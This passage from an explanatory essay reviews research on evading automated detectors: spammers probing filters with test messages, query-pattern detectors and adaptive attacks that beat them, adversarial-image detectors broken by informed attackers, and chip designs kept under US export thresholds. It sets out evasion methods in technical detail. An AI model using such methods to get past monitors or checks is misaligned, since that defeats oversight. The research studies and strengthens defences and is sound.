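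This calculation assumes that every answer is correct. If each one has a 10% chance of being wrong, she has only a 35% chance of getting ten correct answers. She can make each try seven times and go with the majority, which raises her chance of success to 97% but takes 70 tries. If 30% of the answers were wrong, she would have to make each try 43 times, or 430 tries in all, for the same chance of success. Noise therefore slows her down but doesn't stop her, and a filter that is wrong 30% of the time is of little use. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent, because a filter that always makes the same mistake about the same message would give her the same wrong answer all seven times.

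Tries may also cost money. Suppose each costs $20, and she loses 25 cents for every unit she stays below the cutoff. To be safe, she has to stay at the bottom of the remaining range. On average, that puts her below the cutoff by half the width of the range. The first try reduces her expected loss from $1,250 to $625. The sixth would save her only $19.53, less than it costs, so she stops after five. But if she can use what she learns a thousand times, each try saves her a thousand times as much, and she makes 15.

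A penalty for failed tries can have a much larger effect. If the first flagged try closes her account for good, she can't start in the middle and has to work her way up from the bottom. With n tries, of which at most k may fail, she can distinguish between

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)

positions of the cutoff, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of n. She has 1,000 intervals of 10 to distinguish.

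| Failed tries she can afford | Tries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

Closing an account after one failed try works well against someone who can open only one account, but a second account removes most of that protection. Someone with three accounts needs just 19 tries to find the cutoff.

### Finding a cheap message that passes

A spam filter has thousands of unknown weights as well as a cutoff. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) argued that it was unrealistic to assume the spammer knows them, and asked how much he could achieve with test messages alone.

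In their version, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. He also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and every change to it has a cost. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any version that gets past the filter. A type of filter is "ACRE k-learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if the spammer can always find a version that passes and has a cost of at most k times this minimum, using a polynomial number of queries. That number may grow like the square or cube of the number of features, for example, but may not double with every added feature.

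Lowd and Meek proved that for a linear filter whose features are continuous quantities, such as amounts of money, k can be as close to 1 as the spammer likes. He needs to change only the feature that lowers the score most for its cost, and he can find it with a search much like bisection on each feature in turn. They also proved that k is 2 if the features are words that are either present or absent and every change costs the same.

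The proof of the second result starts with any message that passes the filter. The spammer undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the result would still pass. When no such improvement is left, his message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass, at least one of its changes could replace two of his, and he would already have made that swap.

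The spammer can do this without understanding the filter. Lowd and Meek also proved that finding out whether a given word ever affects the outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the spammer needs only one message that passes with few changes.

They tested the word version on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, which counts each word separately. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

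| Filter | Words the spammer could change | Median number of changes | Median cost, relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

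The cost never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum, below the guaranteed limit of 2 times. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the start because the spammer couldn't find a single word that changed the outcome. The algorithm also needs many queries to disguise one message. Lowd and Meek designed it to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email could succeed with far fewer.

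Nelson and colleagues extended the result to filters for which either the blocked region or the passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These include linear filters and detectors that flag anything too far from a typical case. The number of queries needed to reconstruct the boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features, but finding a way past the filter that takes close to the least effort requires only a polynomial number, provided that the total effort is the sum of the effort needed to change each feature.

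They also reduced the number of queries needed when the blocked region is convex, as it is for linear filters. Suppose the search considers W directions (raising or lowering each feature) and needs L halvings to reach the desired precision. A simple search takes at most W × L queries. Their improved version takes at most L + (2√L + 1)W, with √L rounded up. For 1,000 directions and 25 halvings, this reduces the maximum from 25,000 to 11,025. With ten halvings, the maximum falls only from 10,000 to 9,010.

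Evasion can become much harder when the evader measures changes by straight-line distance from the ideal case. For some filters with a convex blocked region and 100 features, any search method would need more than 10³⁷ queries to get within 10% of the minimum distance needed to evade the filter. An evader who accepts twice the minimum would need at least about 1.3 million.

In the theory, the evader also has advantages he may lack in practice. Nelson and colleagues note that he may see only some of the filter's answers or know only some of the features, and that he has to send real emails, whereas their algorithms can test any combination of feature values.

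### How much test messages improve on guesswork

A spammer who wants to disguise many messages can look for a reusable list of "good" words, which the filter associates with legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many of these words it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They compared lists based on test messages with lists based on guesswork. The best guesses were words that are common in public collections of ordinary English but rare in those of spam.

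| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed guesswork | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search for good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table makes guesswork look somewhat more effective than it was, because it uses the collection of English that worked best against each filter. News articles worked best against naive Bayes and worst against maximum entropy, where a spammer who relied on them would have needed 735 words. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, since spammers were already using so many of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of attacks on naive Bayes filters, likewise reports that random words failed but attacks with feedback from the filter were very effective.

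The thorough search is worth 60,000 test messages only if the spammer can use the list often enough. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. This gives small email providers some protection, as long as they don't use the same filter as everyone else.

Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam. But it was easier to defeat with test messages, because it gave some words very large negative weights. When the researchers trained it to use smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist someone who probes it.

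### Hiding scores, limiting queries and retraining

Probing takes longer if a filter hides its scores and shows only whether it blocked a message. If a linear filter showed exact scores, a spammer could add one word at a time and read its weight from the change in the score, so 1,001 messages would reveal 1,000 weights. With yes-or-no answers, he might need around ten queries per word to estimate the weights. But hiding the scores can't prevent any of the attacks described so far, because they all work with yes-or-no answers.

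An email provider can't hide the result of a probe as easily as a bank can hide its alerts, but it can make the result less useful by giving each customer a different filter. Virus Bulletin describes a design that treats common words as neutral and relies on words that an outsider is unlikely to associate with a particular person. A test account would then reveal little about anyone else's filter.

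Limits on the number of queries have a similar weakness to account closures. At 100 test messages a day, the thorough search against naive Bayes would take one account about 20 months, but 620 accounts could finish it in a day. Even under a perfect limit, the spammer could still get through by making informed guesses and sending longer messages. He would need to add 112 words instead of 29 against naive Bayes, and 149 instead of 9 against maximum entropy.

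Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter make random errors, but doubted that this would help much, because a spammer can average them out. If the filter made errors only near the cutoff, he might even learn from them that he is close to it.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy the researchers found effective. When they added good words to the spam in a test set, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% less of it with words from the quick search and 87% less with words from the thorough one. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. After the researchers retrained the filters on examples of the disguised spam, both blocked about as much as before the attack and performed no worse on undisguised spam.

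This test was easy for the retrained filters because the spammer kept using the same list of 1,000 words. A real spammer would look for new words, as in the repeated game. Retraining therefore shortens the time a word list is useful, so the spammer can send fewer messages for each query he made to build it. Retraining works as long as the provider can do it faster than spammers can find new words.

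### Looking for series of similar queries

A spammer who probes a filter by testing words one at a time sends thousands of almost identical messages. The series is suspicious even if each message looks harmless. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for image classifiers, where an attacker submits slightly different versions of a picture until the classifier mislabels it.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector for black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the classifier's answers and not its internal workings. According to *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), which applies the same detector to another kind of attack, it stores recent queries, compares each new one with the most similar stored queries, and raises an alarm if they are too close.

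The detector monitors only queries to the real classifier. An attacker can train his own classifier, find an image that fools it, and submit only that image to the real one. Attackers who chose good words from public text used much the same trick. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore combined their detector with existing defences against such transferred attacks, and claimed only that the combination might withstand a black-box attacker.

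Honest users can send similar queries too. Someone may upload ten photos of the same cake, and a company may email the same invoice with different names. "Too close" is itself a cutoff, so setting it means trading false alarms against misses. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues point out that designers usually pick this cutoff by hand because it seems to work. They derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch, depending on how the detector measures similarity.

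An attacker can also probe the detector's cutoff. Earlier attackers had tried to hide the similarity between their queries by applying simple transformations to each one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced a stronger method called OARS, which uses information gathered about the detector to adapt later queries. OARS clearly outperformed the older methods against four detectors, including the one from 2019 and Blacklight, a more recent design that compares compact fingerprints of the queries. It also succeeded at a high rate against several modified versions of the detectors.

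The detectors are still useful because they stop attackers who don't adapt, and adapting takes effort. But tests against ordinary attacks overstate how secure the detectors are. The filter in the 2004 game also looked good until the spammer responded to it.

A detector published in June 2026 did better against OARS. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS could still fool the protected classifier, but only by adding so much noise to the image that it defeated the purpose of the attack. In the terms used for the trader, the detector had raised the evasion cost. The researchers argue that any other adaptive attack would need similarly heavy noise because their first check is so strict. That prediction is weaker evidence than the test, and OARS came out three years before the new detector, so it wasn't designed to evade it.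 The 2019 detector also seemed promising until someone designed an attack against it.

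## Detectors of manipulated images

An attacker with his own copy of the classifier doesn't need to send a series of similar queries, so the defender has to judge a single image.

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A person might see the same cat in both versions, while the classifier labels the altered one a truck.

### Why small changes are enough

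A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Researchers often run their tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes. Each photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. These tests commonly let the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, a change people can hardly see.

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 numbers by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and answers "truck" if the total is above zero. Changing one number by 8 moves the total by only 0.008. But if an attacker changes every number by 8 in the direction that favours "truck", the total rises by 24.6. The attack works because the attacker chooses the direction of each change. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.4.

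Real image classifiers are neural networks, which are more complicated than a weighted sum. An attacker with a copy can still calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each number would affect the result. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats this step tens or hundreds of times:

x_new = clip(x + α · sign(∇L(x)))

Here L measures how wrong the classifier is about the image x, ∇L is the gradient of L, and α is the step size. Clipping sets any number that has moved past the limit back to the limit.

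Researchers measure the change to an image as a distance and call the limit ε. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in these calculations, so a limit of 8 steps out of 255 becomes 8/255.

### The detector as one more condition

One defence is adversarial training, in which the designer trains the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. This helps, but it tends to make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Many researchers therefore tried to detect altered images and reject them, which looked easier.

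A detector computes a score S(x), often called a detection statistic, and rejects the image x if the score is above a cutoff τ. The score might measure how unsure the classifier is, or how far its internal activity is from what ordinary images produce. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a more elaborate score that combines several summaries of how well an image matches a large set of text descriptions.

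The designer usually sets the threshold τ using ordinary images. If 95% of them score below τ, the detector has a false alarm rate of 5%, which will hold as long as ordinary images stay the same. This procedure can't set the miss rate, because the attacker decides what the altered images look like. The designer can measure misses on a set of known attacks, but if the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to keep the score low, the result is weak evidence of how often the detector will miss images from someone who is.

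Without a detector, the attacker looks for an image x′ within distance ε of the original that the classifier gives the label he wants. With one, he also needs S(x′) ≤ τ. The score usually comes from a neural network too, so he can calculate its gradient and minimise

L_target(x′) + λ · max(S(x′) − τ, 0)

The first part shrinks as the classifier moves towards the label he wants. The second is zero once the detector accepts the image, and λ sets the balance between the two. With 3,072 numbers to adjust, he can often satisfy another condition as well. He could still fail if every nearby image that fools the classifier also gets a high score from the detector, so researchers have to test each detector.

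### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its design but has to train his own copy. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

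Several detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. One examined the outputs of the classifier's inner layers and caught about 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images.

Three of the designs show how an informed attacker works. The simplest retrains the classifier with an extra class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't account for the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

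Another detector measured how densely training images with the same label surrounded an image in the classifier's last inner layer, and rejected the image if this density was below a cutoff. It couldn't work on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals, but it caught altered digits on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner added the density to the attacker's objective and aimed for the median density of the training images, so that an altered digit would look more typical than half of the real ones. They evaded the detector, but the changes became large enough for people to begin to notice.

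The most successful design ran the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off, and rejected images on which the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photos when the attacker did not account for it. Carlini and Wagner first tried adding the variation to their attack's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of their images. They then searched instead for images that fooled many copies of the classifier with random parts switched off, which made the answers agree. This worked 98% of the time.

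| Detector | Average L2 change on MNIST (2.05 without a detector) | Change on CIFAR-10, compared with no detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | 2.26 | Less than 5% larger |
| Density in the last layer | 3.81 | Detector ineffective |
| Variation between random runs | 3.68 | About five times as large, still invisible |

If the researchers had stopped after their first attack on the third detector failed, they would have reported that the detector withstood an informed attacker. But an attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor objective.

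Another detector relied on a side effect of existing attacks. It used a statistical difference between real and altered MNIST digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the edges of the images. MNIST digits are surrounded by a blank border, where standard attacks leave faint marks. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photos have no such border.

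### Retraining the detector against each new attack

A designer might respond by training the detector on the attacks that beat it. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tried this with a detector that Roth and colleagues had published the same year. Roth's detector adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's logits change. Logits are the per-class scores that determine the image's label. With standard attacks, noise tends to push the logits of an altered image back towards the correct class. The detector caught 99% of such images with a false alarm rate of 1%.

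Hosseini and colleagues recorded the average logits of ordinary images in each class, with and without noise, and then altered images until their logits matched those averages. They call this a mimicry attack. After it succeeded, they trained a small neural network to recognise the mimics, attacked that network, retrained it on the new images, and continued for 25 rounds. Each round used 1,000 new altered images and 1,000 ordinary ones.

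| Detector | Attack | Caught, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | Standard | 99.9% |
| Original test | Mimicry | 2.2% |
| Trained on mimics | Mimicry | 62.7% |
| Trained on mimics | Aimed at this detector | 1.7% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | Mimicry | 83.1% |
| Retrained for 25 rounds | Aimed at this detector | 2.9% |

The retrained detector did worse against the last attack than a detector that rejected 5% of all images at random, which would catch 5% of the altered ones. It had become better at recognising mimics but no harder to evade. Unlike the spammer with the fixed word list, this attacker adapted again after the retraining.

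Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logits can't be used to detect adversarial examples. That goes beyond their evidence, which comes from one classifier and a detector that used only 20 numbers per image (ten logits without noise and ten average logits with noise). Detection might work better with more information per image, or with a classifier trained to resist attack.

### Designers who had tested against informed attackers

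By 2020, most designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors. The designers of nearly all thirteen had run adaptive tests of their own. Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence, at least in part, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

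One of the thirteen was the noise detector of Roth and colleagues, who claimed a detection rate of 71.4% in the setting that Tramèr and colleagues used. Roth and colleagues had tried an attack that held up under noise, but the detector flagged it because it made the classifier unusually confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images so that their logits matched those of a single ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the altered images, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise while optimising, it caught none.

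Another detector applied two tests that seem hard to pass together. It rejected an image if noise changed the classifier's answer too much, which happens close to the boundary between two labels, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label, which happens far from the boundary. The designers had combined four goals into one objective, which is hard to optimise because one goal can outweigh the others.

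Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler way to evade the detector. They made an altered image that the classifier was very confident about, blended it with the original, and adjusted the proportions by bisection until the blend passed both tests. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector detected none of the blended images. The designers had added a second cutoff to close the gap left by the first, but a range of images still fell between the two cutoffs.

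A third detector resisted attack better. It used one adversarially trained network per class. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the networks, although only the score for the predicted label matters. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time. At a 5% false alarm rate, their attack reduced the share of images the system handled correctly from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. They doubted that a better attack could lower these figures much further, but even 37% was below what adversarial training achieves without a detector.

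Such attacks can still succeed when a designer makes the score jump around so much that its gradient is useless. One of the thirteen defences did this deliberately inside a classifier, and its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0.16% by estimating the general slope from 20,000 random points around each image.

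They recommend designing a new, simple attack for every defence rather than relying on an automated tool. The leading tool at the time only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely. They also note that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Surviving a list of earlier attacks, even adaptive ones, is therefore only a basic check.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

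The designers of the detectors in these tests may just not have found the right score yet. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that detection is easier than classification.

Take a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. Call it robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From this detector we can build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image z:

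1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker changes x into z by moving it at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search in step 2 must find an input the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of z.

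The search may find an image x′ other than x. Since x′ is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, x′ is at most ε from x. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, so the label of x′ is correct too. The new classifier is therefore right about every version of x within ε/2. If the detector is robust on 75% of images at distance ε, the classifier is right on at least 75% of images under any attack within distance ε/2.

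Error-correcting codes use the same idea. If valid messages are far enough apart for a receiver to detect a certain number of errors, the receiver can correct half that many by choosing the nearest valid message.

A similar construction works in the other direction, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker alters an image by up to ε, the point halfway between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector rejects the altered image if its label is wrong. This detector raises more false alarms, because it also rejects ordinary images close to a boundary.

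### Checking claims about detectors

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he calculated the accuracy that its reported performance would imply for a classifier at half the distance, and compared this with the accuracy of the best classifier he knew of. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the rates of false alarms, misses and ordinary classifier errors from 100%. The results for three of the CIFAR-10 detectors are below.

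| Detector | Claimed accuracy with rejection, at ε | Best classifier's accuracy, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | 75% (L2, 2.9) | 30% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | 96% (L∞, 4/255) | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | 66% (L∞, 8/255) | 79% |

If the first claim were true, the detector's designers would have more than doubled the accuracy of the best robust classifier without mentioning it. The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a similar advance on at least one dataset. More likely, the designers tested their detectors against attacks that were too weak, and most hadn't used adaptive attacks at all. Some may never have meant their figures to cover every possible attack, although Tramèr reads them that way.

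The check can show that a claim is implausible, but passing it doesn't confirm the claim. The detector of Roth and colleagues passes, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

### What the proof leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photo can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, each has nine possible values, and there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Nobody knows a shortcut that works for neural networks in general, though one may exist. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier were equally robust.

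Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier would be surprising. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and some evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that robustness requires more examples no matter how much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers can reach 100% accuracy on altered versions of the training images and still do much worse on new ones. Neither finding settles whether unlimited computing time would help, and Tramèr says he doesn't know.

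Because of the factor of two, it may be possible to reject altered images at twice the distance at which they can be classified correctly, which would be a real gain for a defender. The proof also applies only to measures of distance in which the total distance moved in two steps is never more than the sum of their lengths. The usual measure for stickers and other patches is the area they cover, which doesn't have this property.

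A detector fails the definition of robustness if an evading image exists, even if no one can find it. The proof therefore doesn't cover a detector that is safe only because attackers know too little to find one.

### Guarantees within a radius

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Randomised smoothing obtains such a guarantee by using randomness, which Carlini and Wagner had considered the most promising direction for detectors. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, has the classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

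Suppose the noise on each number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label would get a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an alteration moves the whole cloud. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. The centre starts at a distance R from the boundary, so until the attacker has moved it that far, more than half the cloud remains on the correct side.

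With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.58. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74, so this guarantee doesn't cover many of the alterations in the tests above. More noise increases R only if the classifier can still recognise the noisier copies.

The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, he can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times as much computation and increases the radius only to 0.95, even if all the labels match.

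A classifier with a provable guarantee can be turned into a detector. The defender rejects every image for which he can't prove that the label holds within ε/2, and by the argument above the resulting detector is robust at ε. Tramèr reports results from 2020 and 2021 that used other methods of proof and fit this factor of two almost exactly. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier was guaranteed to be right on 39% of images at 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255. Unlike detection rates on known attacks, these figures can't fall when someone invents a better attack, but about six images in ten had no guarantee.

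An attacker can also make changes outside the radius that a certified defence covers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists a "Shadow Attack" against such defences. If the guarantee is valid, the attack has to make changes larger than the guarantee covers and rely on people overlooking them. A small distance in pixel values is only a rough measure of whether people will notice a change.

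### Attackers who know less, and attacks that cost more

Real attackers may not have access to the defender's detector. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training images, let him build his own classifier and detector, and tested whether his altered images also fooled a system trained on the other half. Of these images, 98% fooled the detector with the extra class, with an average L2 change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector. Against the random runs, 90% succeeded, rising to 98% with a somewhat larger change. For the density detector, the attacker needed only 5% of the training images.

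Keeping a detector's exact settings secret adds little protection if the attacker knows its design. Keeping the design secret protects more, for as long as it stays secret, because several of the detectors caught most attacks that were not designed to evade them.

A detector can also be useful if it just forces attackers to change the image more, but this helps only if something limits how much they can change it. Someone who alters a handwritten digit by 3.81 instead of 2.05 risks a person noticing, if a person looks. On CIFAR-10, the random runs made the necessary change five times as large, but it was still invisible, so a human check would not have helped.

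### Detectors in 2026

Papers that present a new detector now normally include adaptive tests. In *USAD* (2026), for example, the simulated attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, and maximises the classifier's error minus the detection statistic, with no adjustable weight between the two. If such an attack fails, it could be because its goals are poorly balanced, as with the four-part objective that Tramèr and colleagues replaced.

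Better testing has not yet produced a dependable defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that no defence satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work on large models. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it becomes harder to apply as models grow and protects poorly against kinds of change that the designer didn't train for.

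In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. An image's score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. They flag images that score above a cutoff, set separately for each label at the 95th percentile of scores for ordinary images. The measured false alarm rates were between 5.1% and 5.6%.

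They then attacked the verifier and four simpler detectors, aiming each attack at that detector's own score. The table gives the share of successful alterations that the detector accepted. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photos in ten classes.

| Dataset | Simpler detectors, L∞ attack | Verifier, L∞ attack | Verifier, L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–100% | 57% | 96% |
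| SVHN | 97–99% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | Almost 100% | 51% | 38% |

The simpler detectors use the same kinds of score as those from before 2020, and they fail just as completely. The verifier stops over 40% of the L∞ attacks, including two kinds not used in its training. Nearly all of this resistance comes from training on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. Without that training, the share of images accepted on CIFAR-10 rose from 54% to 99.8%.

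Hosseini and colleagues also retrained a detector 25 times on attacks aimed at it, but the retraining did not help against the next attack. The verifier probably did better because it is a full network that takes the whole image as input, and because it faced new attacks throughout its training.

The verifier's results also pass Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 5.6% false alarms, 57.2% misses and 7.0% ordinary errors from 100% leaves about 30% at 8/255. The best classifier in his comparison reached 79% at half that distance, so the claim requires no breakthrough. The true figure may be lower, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far decided in advance which wrong label each attack would aim for. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep the one that works best.

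The verifier trained only on L∞ attacks, which may explain why it accepts about 95% of the images from the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Photo size probably matters too. The L2 limit was 3.0 for every dataset, while the largest change that the L∞ limit allows has an L2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 photo and would be 5.2 on a photo of 96 × 96 pixels, the usual size in STL-10. The L2 attacker could therefore make larger changes than the L∞ attacker on small photos, but not on large ones, which fits the pattern in the table. A real attacker can choose either kind of change, so for CIFAR-10 the 96% is a better guide to the verifier's security than the 57%.

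## Cutoffs in AI regulation: chip exports and training compute

An attacker who knows how an image detector works can calculate which changes will keep an image's score low. Similarly, when a government publishes the figures above which a chip needs an export licence, a chip company can design chips that stay below them, but it can do so openly and lawfully.

### The 2022 export limit and the A800

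In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to keep them from helping its military. The limits come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A chip needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it met both of these conditions:

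- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes (GB) per second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, which many companies used to train AI models, had a processing score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a transfer rate of 400 GB per second. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600, so Nvidia had to make the reduction permanent. It later made the H800, a version of its more powerful H100 with a lower transfer rate.

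A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by falling short of the one that mattered less. The lower transfer rate still slowed training, because companies train large models on many chips that constantly exchange results. Suppose these exchanges take up 20% of the training time on A100s and the chips can't calculate while they wait. At two thirds of the A100's transfer rate, the exchanges take 1.5 times as long, and the whole job takes 10% longer. That would be inconvenient, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded company.

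### The 2023 rewrite

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the limits were nearly as good for training as those inside, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the transfer rate from the test. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that rate, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out.

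The new test uses two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is the old processing score with clearer counting rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors.

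For data centre chips going to China, the limits were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |

After receiving notice, the bureau had 25 days to decide whether to let the exporter proceed without a licence.

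The density limit keeps buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones, such as three chips with a TPP of 1,700 in place of one with a TPP of 5,100. Under the new rule, a chip with a TPP of 1,700 avoids the licence only if its area is more than 287 square millimetres, and avoids the notice only if its area is more than 531. Larger chips cost more to make, so the limit makes evasion more expensive. It doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600, but a buyer who uses chips that weak has to connect more of them.

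The A800 and H800 were now well within the licence requirement, since Nvidia had never reduced their processing power. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its published specifications imply a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the notification threshold, and a density of about 2.9, below the other limit of 3.2. For the Chinese market, Nvidia also switched off about a ninth of the processing cores in its RTX 4090 gaming card, which reduced the card's TPP from about 5,300 to 4,700. The rule exempts chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

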